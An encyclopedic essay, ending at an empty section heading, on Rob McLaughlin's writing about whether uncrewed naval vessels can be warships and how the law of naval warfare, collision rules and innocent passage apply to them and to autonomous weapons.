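# Rob McLaughlin on uncrewed naval vessels and autonomous weapons in international law

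## McLaughlin's career, his book with Hitoshi Nasu, and the law they work with

Rob McLaughlin is an Australian professor of international law and a former naval officer. Since 2011 he has written about uncrewed naval vessels and about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. He asks how the existing law of the sea and law of armed conflict (the international rules on how to fight wars, also called international humanitarian law) apply to them. Navies use uncrewed vessels to hunt mines, survey, spy and, recently, sink ships. The main treaties are older than nearly all of these craft. The collision regulations date from 1972 and the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) from 1982, and their drafters assumed that vessels would have crews. McLaughlin thinks general principles can govern these vessels and weapons for now, and that detailed new rules should wait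 until navies have more experience with them.

### From the navy to the university

McLaughlin began in the Royal Australian Navy as a seaman officer, the branch that navigates and fights the ship, and later became a legal officer. According to his profile at Charles Sturt University, he served in surface ships and submarines and deployed to East Timor, to Iraq and on border protection operations. He then held most of the navy's senior legal jobs, including fleet legal officer, adviser on strategic legal questions, head of the Naval Legal Service, and the Department of Defence director responsible for international law and operations. According to his profile at The Conversation, he was also one of the counsel assisting the inquiry into HMAS Sydney II, the cruiser lost with all hands in 1941. He reached the rank of Commodore. During his career he also earned degrees in history, law and international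 relations, and a doctorate at Cambridge.

His published biographies give no dates for his naval posts, but his civilian posts are easier to put in order. By 2011, when he published the article *Unmanned Naval Vehicles at Sea*, he was at the law college of the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. From 2012 to 2014 he was the first head of the maritime crime programme at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. The 2014 book still lists him as an associate professor at ANU. In May 2019 he published the essay *Five Potential Drivers of the Relationship between LOAC and Technology* (LOAC is the law of armed conflict). Its byline lists him as Professor of Military Security Law at UNSW Canberra and director of a centre for the study of armed conflict.

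He moved to the University of Wollongong almost at once. His university profile dates his professorship at its ocean research centre, ANCORS, from 3 June 2019, though a second entry gives 2022 as the start of a faculty appointment there. Wollongong is still his main post. His author page at Just Security, an American online journal of law and security, carries articles from 2026 and describes him as Professor of International Law at Wollongong. He is also an honorary professor at ANU, a non-resident senior fellow at the US Naval War College's Stockton Center for International Law, and a Fellow of the Australian Academy of Law.

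McLaughlin's naval service shows in the questions he raises in his 2014 chapter on uncrewed vessels. He asks whether a controller ashore can keep a proper lookout using a radar picture sent from the vessel. A warship passing through an archipelago may send its helicopter ahead as one of its sensors, and he asks whether its drone may do the same. He also asks what changes when a coastal state finds a submerged craft in waters it claims and can sink it without killing anyone, and what a commander has to know about a machine's record before sending it against a target.

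The same background sometimes leads McLaughlin to rely on professional confidence where an outsider would want evidence. Based on his own experience, he finds it inconceivable that a navy would fail to investigate the first casualties caused by a fully autonomous combat vessel. He may well be right about the Australian navy, but less obviously about every navy that will own such vessels.

### The 2014 book

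His co-editor, Hitoshi Nasu, taught law at ANU from 2007 to 2017 and co-directed its Centre for Military and Security Law, according to the United States Military Academy at West Point. Nasu first studied new weapons through his work on nanotechnology, which he wrote about for the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012. He later held a chair at Exeter. In September 2021 the Lieber Institute (2021), the academy's centre for the law of war, announced that he had joined as a professor of law. He is still there and, like McLaughlin, is a senior fellow at the Stockton Center.

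*New Technologies and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Nasu and McLaughlin 2013) grew out of a workshop of scholars and practitioners at ANU in September 2012. It has fifteen chapters and 259 pages. T.M.C. Asser Press of The Hague released the e-book on 23 December 2013 and the hardcover in January 2014, so citations usually give 2014.

Between the editors' introduction and conclusion, the book has five parts:

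- General issues: William Boothby surveys the legal challenges, Stephen Coleman takes the ethics, and Damian Copeland covers the legal review of new weapons.
- Cyber technology: Boothby again, on where cyber hostilities fit in international law, and David Midson on territory and sovereignty.
- Outer space: two chapters by Duncan Blake, the first on how armed forces use space and the second on the law that applies.
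- Nanotechnology: one chapter on the law of armed conflict, one by Margaret Kosal on biological proliferation and arms control, and one by Thomas Faunce on military attacks on photosynthesis.
- Unmanned technologies: Ian Henderson and Bryan Cavanagh on aircraft, Jeffrey Thurnher on autonomous weapon systems, and McLaughlin on naval vehicles.

One of the book's fifteen chapters covers naval material. At the time, the sea was a minor topic in a debate about drones over Pakistan and attacks on computer networks.

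The editors divide the book by technology because of a premise they set out at the start. In *Conundrum of New Technologies in the Law of Armed Conflict*, McLaughlin and Nasu argue that understanding a new technology's effect on warfare requires examining its specific characteristics and the particular problems it creates for the law and on the battlefield. They place this in a long history of lawyers trying to keep up with new weapons, sometimes by banning them one at a time. Their notes run from a church council's canon of 1139, through the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 on small explosive projectiles, to the treaties on blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions.

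The editors wanted to know what legal challenges the new technologies raise, especially where people can foresee humanitarian harm, and how the law might develop in response. In the closing chapter, *Challenges of New Technologies for the Law of Armed Conflict*, Nasu and McLaughlin report the prevailing view at the workshop that existing law "remains flexible enough" to meet the challenges of new and anticipated technologies. They add that many of the chapters reinforced this view but identified some "seams" where the law's application or interpretation needs more informed debate.

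This finding is weaker evidence than it might seem. It primarily reports what most people at a meeting thought in September 2012, and the chapters that agree with it grew out of the same project, so they are hardly an independent check. "Flexible enough" is also a modest standard, because a rule can cover a new weapon and still leave people arguing about what it requires. The editors roughly concede this when they mention the seams. The book is better evidence that informed lawyers saw no major gap in the law than that the law gives clear answers.

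Later writers have used the book as a reference work. Kawai (2020), in a policy brief for the Toda Peace Institute, calls it a comprehensive study of how weapons built on emerging technologies affect humanitarian law, but cites it only in passing in a survey of the literature and does not test the editors' conclusion.

### The rules on attack

Three main rules apply when someone plans an attack. Distinction requires the attacker to target only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and their property would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike is not unlawful merely because it kills civilians. Under the rule of precautions, the attacker must first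 do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose means and methods of attack that avoid or minimize civilian harm.

All three appear in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 of the Protocol also requires a weapons review, in which a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The review is important for autonomous weapon systems because their designers decide in advance much of what a soldier would otherwise decide on the spot.

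The rules also apply at sea, but differently. McLaughlin (2025), in *Some current (and enduring) challenges*, explains that a commander on land has to consider the status and conduct of persons, while a commander at sea targets the platform, meaning the ship or aircraft. The crew takes its status from the ship. An auxiliary is a vessel other than a warship that a state's armed forces own or exclusively control and use for non-commercial service. McLaughlin's example is the American survey ship USNS Bowditch, with 24 civilian mariners and 27 military personnel. An enemy auxiliary is a military objective just as a warship is, so on his account the civilians aboard may be attacked along with it and do not count as collateral damage. He acknowledges another school, which would still formally apply proportionality but expect the military advantage to outweigh the civilian deaths nearly every time.

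The same logic can protect sailors. Civilian crew members of an enemy merchant ship who fight back against a warship and lose become prisoners of war, whereas a civilian on land who attacked enemy forces might face a criminal trial.

The law of naval warfare classifies ships first by what they are and only then considers the people aboard. It therefore mostly works for attacks on uncrewed vessels, since an enemy navy's vessel is no harder to classify as a target when it has no crew. The law is harder to apply when the uncrewed vessel carries out the attack. Only warships have belligerent rights, the full legal powers to conduct hostilities at sea, and UNCLOS defines a warship partly by its crew.

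### The zones of the sea

What a vessel may do also depends on where it is. UNCLOS divides the sea into zones by distance from baselines, which normally follow the low-water line along the coast.

The territorial sea extends up to 12 nautical miles (about 22 kilometres) from the coast. The coastal state is sovereign there, but foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, which lets them sail through as long as they do nothing against the state's peace, good order or security. Submarines and other underwater vehicles must travel on the surface and show their flag. The exclusive economic zone extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. The coastal state controls fishing, seabed resources and other economic uses there, but ships of every state have freedom of navigation. The high seas are beyond this zone and open to all, and a ship there is mainly under the jurisdiction of the state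 whose flag it flies.

Naval officers learn these lines early, and the U.S. Navy (2022) opens its legal handbook for commanders with a chapter on them. A few hundred metres can decide whether an operation is lawful. In McLaughlin's view, a foreign warship may not collect intelligence just inside the 12-mile line but is entitled to do so just outside it. Where two states draw their baselines differently, they can sincerely disagree about which side of the line a submarine is on.

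### Manuals written by experts

Most treaties on naval warfare date from around 1907, and states have shown little interest in replacing them. Groups of experts have instead written manuals that restate the law in modern form. The best known for the sea is the San Remo Manual. *San Remo Manual on International Law Applicable to Armed Conflicts at Sea* (1994), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how it was written. The experts met once a year, from Bochum in 1989 to Livorno in 1994, and worked from reports that rapporteurs wrote between meetings. They adopted the text in June 1994, and it was published the next year. The ICRC notes in its online casebook that the manual is not binding, but that it brings the later Geneva law into naval warfare and clearly formulates both distinction and precautions for attacks at sea.

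McLaughlin and Nasu consider the San Remo Manual arguably the template for this way of making "soft law", rules that have no formal force but still shape what governments and courts take the law to be. The Tallinn Manual used the same approach for cyber operations, and the Woomera Manual project set out to do so for space.

McLaughlin is warier in his 2019 essay. He is not even sure that everyone accepts such manuals as soft law. He observes that experts may draft such texts precisely because states do not want to make binding rules on a subject, and that the experts can then reach conclusions that states refuse to accept. His example is the ICRC's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities, which some states rejected. States that dislike a result may sponsor a text of their own, or even a treaty.

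### Remote control and autonomy

An uncrewed vessel moves under its own power on or under the water with nobody aboard. A person elsewhere steers a remotely controlled vessel through a data link, using data from its sensors. An autonomous vessel uses its own software to make decisions from the sensor data. Many vessels combine the two. For example, a boat might avoid collisions by itself but wait for a person to order an attack. Calling a vessel "autonomous" is therefore not very informative unless one specifies which function is meant.

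People worry about autonomy in weapons when it extends to choosing and attacking targets. In *Some Legal Aspects of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, McLaughlin (2021) told his audience that definitions varied widely and recommended the ICRC's proposal, under which a weapon is autonomous if it selects and attacks targets without human intervention. He thought this definition addressed the core of many concerns about "meaningful human control", a proposed standard, with no agreed meaning, for how far people must control a weapon's use of force. Naval mines raised a similar problem before the phrase existed, since a mine needs no human decision at the moment it explodes. McLaughlin's 2014 chapter mentions mobile mines that travel to a site, recognise a ship by its sound and then decide to attack.

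The distinction also affects a vessel's legal status. The Strategist's *How should the law treat underwater maritime autonomous vehicles?* says that a remotely controlled craft could at least arguably meet the definition of a warship, but that the definition poses a problem for a fully autonomous one.

### His writing on the subject, 2011 to 2026

The 2011 article already had the "adequacy of the law" in its subtitle. It ran to sixteen pages in the University of Tasmania's *Journal of Law, Information and Science*. The 2014 chapter, "Unmanned Naval Vehicles and the Law of Naval Warfare", develops the theme. Most of its detail concerns the legal status of the vessels and what happens when navies use them to probe one another.

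In the 2019 essay he names five things that could upset the arrangement: the reluctance of states to negotiate new treaties; a technology so novel that analogies with older ones fail; a shocking incident that mobilises the public, as cluster munitions in Lebanon did in 2006; a change in a related body of law; and a manual that states feel they must correct. He presents these as possible turning points and does not predict any of them. He would look first for a failure of analogy in a really significant advance in artificial intelligence with clear military consequences.

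In 2020 Natalie Klein, Douglas Guilfoyle, Md Saiful Karim and McLaughlin published "Maritime Autonomous Vehicles: New Frontiers in the Law of the Sea" in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly*. The University of Queensland includes it in a reading list on uncrewed maritime vehicles, along with work by Simon McKenzie on when such a craft counts as a ship. On 8 April 2021 McLaughlin gave his talk on autonomous weapons at a Sir Richard Williams Foundation conference in Canberra, which he ended with the risks of an early and comprehensive ban. That year he and Klein also published an article in the *International Journal of Marine and Coastal Law* on the legal issues that arise when drug traffickers use uncrewed vessels.

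McLaughlin and his three co-authors on the 2020 article also edited *Maritime Autonomous Vehicles and International Law* (2025), a Routledge volume of fourteen chapters on a subject that had filled a single chapter in 2014. Much of the book is about peacetime. Three chapters deal with overarching issues, including Henrik Ringbom's on the duties of flag states. Five cover military matters: James Kraska on sovereign immunity (the protection of a state's warships and other non-commercial ships from seizure by other states), David Letts and Raul Pedrozo on maritime drones in war, McKenzie on navigational rights, McLaughlin on long-range underwater surveillance, and Tracy Reynolds and Nasu on electronic interference with the vehicles. Four more concern crime and policing, from piracy to stowaways and illegal fishing. The last two, by Yurika Ishii and Sofia Galani, cover civil liability and polar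 waters.

McLaughlin's article for the *International Review of the Red Cross*, also from 2025, is about naval warfare in general. It opens with the growing danger of armed conflict at sea and a worry that lawyers have forgotten the rules for it. One of the risks he lists is the temptation to draw analogies from the law of land warfare. In 2019 he had described analogy as more or less the default method for fitting new technology into the law. The two positions are compatible, since comparing a new weapon with an old one is different from applying a land rule at sea. Together, though, they limit the use of analogy, because a rule developed for drones over land may not suit a drone ship.

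His most recent articles, published by Just Security in 2026, are illustrated with photographs of crewed ships. One shows the tanker Marinera, which US forces seized between Iceland and Scotland that January, and another shows a Thai bulk carrier smoking after an attack near the Strait of Hormuz in March.

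## Whether a vessel without a crew can be a warship

Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries the outward marks of that state's warships. Its commander must be an officer whom the government has commissioned and whose name appears in the service list or an equivalent. The ship must also be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline".

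A navy can easily own an uncrewed vessel and paint the right marks on it, but the other elements of the definition of a warship are harder to meet. UNCLOS uses "ship" and "vessel" interchangeably and defines neither. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, note that it seems to have been written for ships with people aboard, since Article 94 requires the flag state to put every ship in the charge of a qualified master and officers. Some marine pollution treaties define ships to include nearly anything that floats. Schmitt and Goddard think it is too early to say whether an uncrewed vessel is a ship under UNCLOS, and they look to state practice for an answer. Most of the dispute is about the commander and the crew.

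### McLaughlin's answer in 2014

In his 2014 chapter, McLaughlin accepts that the words "under the command of" could, on their own, cover an officer who commands from a distance. He doubts this reading when the words are combined with the crew requirement, because he finds it hard to see how "manned" could cover a person at a console ashore. To include that person, one would have to argue that the console and the controller are physically part of the vessel, which he calls questionable. He concludes that a vessel controlled from shore, whether semi-autonomous or fully autonomous, is not strictly a warship.

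McLaughlin treats a vessel controlled from a warship differently, as one of that ship's systems, much like its helicopter. The vessel partly shares the ship's status. The German navy's handbook supports this view by giving drones under a warship's control the warship's legal status and immunity. A passage in the 2007 American handbook seemed to imply the opposite, that an uncrewed craft's status does not depend on the platform that launches it. But the passage comes from a section on "other naval craft", not warships, and McLaughlin thinks it means only that a government drone launched from a commercial ship keeps its immunity.

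Schmitt and Goddard read the same passage more broadly. They think the word "craft" suggests that the Americans were relying on the immunity of state property in general. Both readings fit the text, but the broader one is more useful to a navy because it protects a drone even if the drone does not count as a ship.

McLaughlin puts vessels with no parent warship in another UNCLOS category, the government ship on non-commercial service. UNCLOS does not define this category, so a ship in it does not need a commander or a crew, and it has the same sovereign immunity as a warship. He therefore sees no need to stretch the definition of a warship.

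### The seized glider and the limits of immunity

On 15 December 2016, Chinese forces seized an American underwater glider in the South China Sea, about 50 nautical miles from the Philippine coast. The survey ship USNS Bowditch, which McLaughlin later used as his example of an auxiliary, was recovering the glider at the time. The US Department of Defense said the glider had been collecting data on salinity, water temperature and the speed of sound. It called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel of the United States" and demanded it back, and China returned it five days later.

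The United States could object to China's seizure of the glider without calling it a warship or even a vessel. In *The Legal Characterization of Lethal Autonomous Maritime Systems*, Nasu and Letts (2020) argue that US government ownership alone meant China had no right to take it. They add that the Bowditch was controlling the glider, so one can also argue that the glider's independent status never came into question. McLaughlin's approach works well in this case.

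In war, immunity does not protect an uncrewed military vessel from an enemy, who may attack it or take it as booty. It also does not give the vessel any right to attack. That right belongs to warships, along with other belligerent rights such as searching and capturing merchant ships and enforcing a blockade. The enemy may therefore attack an auxiliary, which may use force only to defend itself.

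A government ship that is not a warship has the same problem, which McLaughlin does not address when he discusses status in the 2014 chapter. He shows that navies need not stretch Article 29 to protect their vessels from seizure, but they may have other reasons to do so.

### Whether the crew can be somewhere else

In their 2020 article, Klein, Guilfoyle, Karim and McLaughlin are more open to remote command. They trace the definition of a warship to the 1907 Hague convention on converting merchant ships into warships, whose conditions on command and discipline passed through a 1958 treaty into UNCLOS. The definition was originally meant to stop privateering, the licensing of private shipowners to attack enemy ships, which states had banned in the Paris Declaration of 1856. Klein and her colleagues also argue that "command", in the COLREGs and in Australian doctrine, concerns responsibility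 rather than physical presence, so they consider it arguable that an officer can command a warship remotely.

McLaughlin made part of this argument in 2014, when he wrote about the collision rules that "command" concerns a vessel's ability to respond to orders and that a remote link could be enough. He did not apply the idea to Article 29 because of the word "manned". The 2020 argument about command does not resolve that problem, since a ship can have a commander and still lack a crew, so the case for treating an uncrewed vessel as a warship also depends on the historical argument.

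Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg, a German professor of international law, relies on it heavily in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein*. He writes that privateers often hired criminals, so the drafters cared about military discipline and not about manning as such. He even says that the definition does not require a manned ship. That is too strong, because the definition includes the words "manned by a crew". It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people under military discipline can man a ship from somewhere else.

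In *The Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare* (2023), Kraska, Pedrozo and colleagues recognise every state's right to designate an uncrewed vessel as a warship. McLaughlin and Heintschel von Heinegg are two of the manual's nine authors. McLaughlin may not agree with every line of a joint text, but he put his name to a position close to the reverse of his 2014 conclusion. He was not one of the four authors who edited the second edition.

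That edition goes a little further: Letts (2025), in *Updated Newport Manual on the Law of Naval Warfare*, quotes a new passage under which an autonomous vessel operating "independently of human decision-making" may still have a commander, and a crew "serving on board another ship or ashore". This is easy to accept when somebody ashore steers the vessel, but if nobody ashore makes the decisions, it is hard to say what the crew does that amounts to manning the ship.

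The US Navy takes a similar view in its 2022 handbook. Cynthia Parmley and Raul Pedrozo explain in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) that the Chief of Naval Operations can designate an uncrewed vessel as a warship. The vessel must be commanded by a commissioned officer and manned by a disciplined crew, but both may do this "by remote or other means". McLaughlin's 2014 reading of the American position is therefore out of date.

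The handbook and the manual are closer to one authority than two, because the Stockton Center at the US Naval War College and Pedrozo worked on both.

Schmitt and Goddard disagree. They think one would have to stretch "command" to include remote control, and that on a plain reading a vessel with nobody aboard is not "manned". They say the criteria may soften in time, but for now uncrewed vessels cannot be warships. *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, by SCSPI, a Chinese think tank that follows the South China Sea, calls the handbook's treatment of sea drones the "most egregious example" of an American attempt to make international law unilaterally.

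This complaint has some merit. The usual rules of treaty interpretation give weight to later practice when it shows that the parties agree on what a treaty means, and the United States is not a party to UNCLOS. Its practice can help form customary law, but only if enough other states accept it.

Schmitt and Goddard have the better argument on the wording alone, but the other side better explains the wording's purpose, and a treaty interpreter has to consider both. Calling the warship status of a remotely controlled vessel "arguable" seems about right. The case for a fully autonomous vessel is weaker.

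The Oslo Manual, a set of expert rules that Yoram Dinstein and Arne Willy Dahl published in 2020, leaves open whether uncrewed vessels are warships, or even ships, but would allow them to attack and exercise other belligerent rights on three conditions: the armed forces operate them, they carry military markings, and the people who control or deploy them are under regular armed forces discipline. Setting a vessel's objectives and limits in advance counts as control, so an autonomous vessel can qualify.

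This keeps the parts of Article 29 that excluded privateers and drops the rest. The rule is sensible but has little basis in existing law. The commentary relies on what practice "seems to suggest" about how states use these vessels now and will in future.

### Sea Hunter under four labels

Sea Hunter is an American trimaran, 132 feet (40 metres) long, that cost about $23 million. It is meant to find quiet diesel-electric submarines and follow them from up to two miles away while reporting their position. Schmitt and Goddard say it can operate for three months at a time and patrol up to 10,000 nautical miles, with a person supervising. It could carry torpedoes, but a person would have to order it to launch them.

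In his 2021 talk, McLaughlin asked whether Sea Hunter could lawfully carry out this mission if it qualified only as an auxiliary. The answer depends on how the vessel is classified and on what "mission" includes.

| If Sea Hunter is | In peacetime | In war |
|---|---|---|
| a warship | It has sovereign immunity and a warship's rights of passage | It may attack a submarine and exercise the other belligerent rights |
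| an auxiliary | It has the same immunity | It may support warships and defend itself, but may not attack |
| a system of a parent warship | It shares the parent's status | It may take part in an attack that the parent carries out |
| a weapon | It is immune as state property but has no right of passage | Forces entitled to attack may use it, under the rules for weapons |

As an auxiliary, Sea Hunter could still follow a submarine, because following is not an attack. James Kraska, in the Lieber Institute's *A Map to the Second Edition of the Newport Manual* (2025), quotes new guidance that auxiliaries may supply sensor information if their contribution "does not involve command or control of the associated attack". On that view, Sea Hunter could report a submarine's position to a frigate, and the frigate could sink it. Sea Hunter could not fire its own torpedoes except in self-defence. The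 distinction between supplying information and taking part in the attack becomes less clear if the frigate's weapon relies on Sea Hunter's data all the way to the target.

Treating an uncrewed vessel as a system of a parent warship would permit it to do more, but Schmitt and Goddard say the parent must have enough control to be the one really exercising the right. A helicopter that flies ahead of its ship and returns within hours easily meets that test, but a vessel that patrols on its own for three months may not.

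"Weapon" is an awkward label for Sea Hunter. Nasu and Letts suggest that an armed autonomous vessel is likely to count as a torpedo if its owner intends to use it only once, but not if the owner can recover and reuse it. Under a 1907 rule, a torpedo must become harmless once it has missed its target. They point out that it is unclear when a vessel that navigates for itself has missed. Sea Hunter returns to port, so any torpedoes it carried would be the weapons, rather than the vessel itself. Weapons also have no right to pass through another state's territorial sea, so a navy that called Sea Hunter a weapon would give up a right that is valuable in peacetime.

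Even if an uncrewed vessel were classed as a warship, it would have practical difficulty exercising some of a warship's rights. Nasu and Letts ask how a vessel with nobody aboard could physically inspect a merchant ship, as the right of visit and search may require. They think this difficulty may count against classing such a vessel as a warship.

The labels can overlap because they come from different bodies of law. McLaughlin wrote in 2014 that an uncrewed craft is a means of warfare under the law of armed conflict and a vessel or system under the law of the sea. But he still needs to say which label determines whether the craft may attack. In 2021 he listed the warship question among the problems that lawyers need to solve now, and took it as some indication that existing law is adequate for the moment. That is fair if "adequate" means that the law has categories to argue about, but an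 officer deciding whether to arm Sea Hunter would want a clearer answer.

### Civilian operators ashore

Warship status also affects a vessel's operators. If Sea Hunter is a warship with a remote crew, Article 29 requires that crew to be under military discipline, so its members will normally belong to the armed forces. An enemy who captures them must treat them as prisoners of war and may not prosecute them for lawful attacks.

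The status of civilian operators is less certain. Civilians who sail on an auxiliary or another government ship can become prisoners of war because they belong to its crew. It is unclear whether a civilian who operates a vessel from an office ashore also belongs to its crew. A state that counts remote operators as crew when it designates its own warships could hardly deny prisoner-of-war status to enemy remote operators it captures, but no settled rule requires it to grant that status.

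If the vessel is only a weapon, its operator cannot derive a legal status from it. A civilian who uses it to attack is taking a direct part in hostilities from land. That civilian loses protection from attack during that time and may be tried if captured. Under the Oslo Manual's conditions, civilians may write a vessel's software, but the people who control or deploy it for an attack must be under military discipline.

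Some uncrewed vessels sometimes carry civilians. Lawfare, an American online journal of national security law, lists how these civilians affect a vessel's legal status as an unanswered question.

### Attack boats in the Black Sea

Clare (2025), in *A Navy of Necessity*, describes Ukraine's campaign as the first large-scale wartime use of uncrewed surface vessels. Ukraine lost its navy in the first weeks of the Russian invasion in 2022. By mid-2023 it had used improvised boats to force the Russian fleet onto the defensive, and grain exports by sea had resumed.

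Ukraine could hardly rely on the status of parent warships, because its navy was gone. But Letts reports that the second edition of the Newport Manual classifies the remotely controlled, expendable boats full of explosives that both Russia and Ukraine have used as "weapons" and not "warships". A unit that launches such a boat from the coast is therefore in much the same position as a coastal battery firing a missile, and the boat needs no commander or crew of its own.

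The manual's editors made this classification, not either government. It is convincing for a boat that blows itself up against a hull. It would not cover a boat that fires missiles and returns to reload, because that boat is not expendable and, on Nasu and Letts's test, is not a torpedo. Such a boat would raise the same problem as Sea Hunter.

The use of uncrewed boats in the Black Sea gives McLaughlin some support, because lawyers could fit the most common attack boats into an old category without a new treaty. It also strengthens an objection to waiting for experience. In 2020, Nasu and Letts urged states to agree on the status of lethal autonomous vessels before deploying them, because states rarely give up a weapon once it has proved its value. Ukraine's boats have since proved valuable, and UNIDIR's *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025) reports that a growing number of states are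 developing uncrewed vessels for military use.

### The San Remo revision

The experts revising the San Remo Manual have disagreed about the same question. A small group began the work in 2019 with the backing of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL), according to the institute's *San Remo Manual launching the drafting phase of the project*. Heintschel von Heinegg recalls that at the group's second session, held online, many of the experts opposed treating certain uncrewed vessels as warships. Some members also disliked the slow pace and the tight limits on changing the main rules, so they left and drafted the Newport Manual.

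Their departure makes the Newport Manual weaker evidence of agreement among experts, because the remaining group no longer had to persuade those opponents.

The San Remo project has since restarted with a larger steering committee. The IIHL's *San Remo Manual update process launched at the Institute* lists the Norwegian Red Cross and the ICRC among the committee's members. The project's experts met in Sanremo from 1 to 4 September 2025. The IMRF, the international federation of maritime rescue services, is contributing and wants the new text to cover uncrewed systems. In October 2025 the ICRC's *The humanity compass navigating the protection of civilians in naval warfare* described the update as ongoing.

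## Navigation, surveillance and policing by uncrewed vessels

### Keeping a lookout with nobody aboard

The COLREGs apply to all vessels on the high seas and connected waters. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight as well as by hearing", which is hard to apply to a vessel with nobody aboard. In his 2014 chapter, McLaughlin argues that sensors can meet this requirement. He sees little difference between an officer relying on radar in thick fog and a controller ashore who reads the same picture over a data link. If the radar fails, the officer has to look out and listen for other ships' fog signals. McLaughlin thinks a controller who receives the same sights and sounds could navigate just as safely.

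The comparison assumes a working data link, and a controller who loses that link sees nothing, whereas an officer whose radar fails can still look out of the window. Reynolds and Nasu (2025), in *The Legality of Electromagnetic Interference with Maritime Autonomous Vehicles*, are more cautious than McLaughlin. They say an uncrewed vessel can comply with Rule 5 only if "sight" and "hearing" include what its cameras and microphones send to the operator, and that states may need to amend the treaty. McLaughlin's reading is still reasonable, because Rule 5 also requires vessels to use all available means to judge the risk of collision.

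McLaughlin admits that a fully autonomous vessel complicates matters because no controller is watching. But he thinks avoiding collisions is much easier to automate than identifying targets, and that software could remove some of the human errors that now cause collisions.

The COLREGs also give a special status to a vessel "not under command", which other vessels must keep clear of. McLaughlin says this status depends on the ability to manoeuvre, although the phrase read literally might cover any vessel without a commander aboard. A crewed ship that has lost its engines therefore qualifies, but a drone that responds to orders over a remote link does not. He is surely right, since otherwise a navy could make everyone else give way by taking the crew off. On this reading, a remotely controlled vessel does become "not under command" if it loses its link and cannot avoid collisions by itself.

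McLaughlin adds that the rules cover any craft that can propel itself through the water, whether or not it carries cargo or people. A floating log is exempt because it cannot take avoiding action. Underwater gliders are a harder case because, on the surface, they can hardly avoid a tanker. They move by changing their buoyancy, and The Strategist notes that currents can push them off course.

He also expects most uncrewed surface vessels to travel faster than many of the ships around them, which would narrow the directions from which a collision can come. Two vessels on steady courses collide only if the bearing from one to the other stays constant. Suppose the faster vessel travels at speed U and the slower one at speed v. Let θ be the angle between the faster vessel's bow and the line joining the two, and φ the angle between the slower vessel's course and that line. The bearing stays constant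 only if U sin θ = v sin φ. Since sin φ cannot exceed 1, sin θ cannot exceed v/U. A slower vessel astern can also satisfy this condition, but it falls further behind. The faster vessel can therefore collide with the slower one only if the slower one is within arcsin(v/U) of its bow.

A drone travelling at 40 knots can collide with a 15-knot freighter only if the freighter is within about 22 degrees either side of the drone's bow, or 49 degrees for a 30-knot ship. But if the drone slows to 10 knots to survey something, the freighter can hit it from any direction. The arc of possible collision also turns when the drone does, so the drone must already be tracking what is to its sides. Rule 5 also makes no exception for fast vessels. McLaughlin accepts that the lookout must remain all-round and claims only that it can concentrate on the arc ahead.

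Commercial shipping now has more detailed rules. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, adopted a safety code for autonomous ships, which took effect on 1 July but is voluntary for states. According to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), the code covers navigation, connectivity, remote operations centres, fire safety, and search and rescue. The master keeps overall responsibility even when ashore. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* adds that the code applies to a remotely operated or autonomous ship even if it has crew aboard.

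The IMO plans a trial period to gather experience, followed by a binding code that it expects to adopt by 1 July 2030 and bring into force on 1 January 2032. McLaughlin recommended a similar order in 2014, with practice first and detailed rules afterwards. The IMO's plan is only limited support for his recommendation, because the code covers cargo ships under the SOLAS safety convention, which exempts warships. Naval drones are still subject to the COLREGs and to whatever rules their own navies adopt.

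### Passage through other states' waters

Innocent passage is a right of ships, so an uncrewed craft's rights in the territorial sea depend partly on whether it is a ship. McKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Ocean Technology and Navigational Rights*, argues that uncrewed craft can exercise these rights without real difficulty. Veal, Tsimplis and Serdy, in *The legal status and operation of unmanned maritime vehicles*, warn that many uncrewed craft may not count as ships and so may have no such rights. Both views are plausible because the craft range from 30-metre robot submarines, which look like ships, to gliders that two people can lift, which do not. Commodore Ian Park, the Royal Navy's head of legal, asks in his slides for *Unmanned Maritime Systems in the Underwater Environment* (2026) whether to call the craft vessels, vehicles or something else.

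The wording of UNCLOS gives some support to the view that large underwater craft have a right of innocent passage. Article 20, which requires "submarines and other underwater vehicles" to surface, is among the rules on innocent passage for all ships. It would be odd to regulate how these vehicles pass if they had no right to do so.

According to the Cambridge Blog, the surfacing rule developed from the neutrality laws of the First World War. It suits a crewed submarine, which gives up concealment in exchange for passage. An uncrewed vehicle built to spend weeks underwater can also obey the rule, but surfacing defeats most of its purpose.

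Island states such as Indonesia have archipelagic sea lanes, which are routes that foreign ships and aircraft may pass through. Article 53 of UNCLOS requires them to proceed in their "normal mode" and without delay. Neither a warship nor a patrol aircraft flying independently may patrol back and forth in the lane. McLaughlin points out that a warship's helicopter may fly ahead to identify a ship over the horizon and then return, because the helicopter is one of the warship's sensors and the warship is the unit making the passage. He applies the same reasoning to a drone that the warship launches.

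This works well for a small aerial drone that takes off and lands while the ship keeps moving, but less well for underwater vehicles. Chen (2025), in *MAV-ISR*, describes a rival reading in which a ship that stops to release or recover a vehicle breaks the requirement of continuous and expeditious passage. A vehicle that stays in the lane for days after its parent ship has gone is also hard to describe as that ship's sensor. McLaughlin ties his example to safe navigation, so it would not justify using a drone to study the island state's naval base while passing.

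### Surveillance on either side of the 12-mile line

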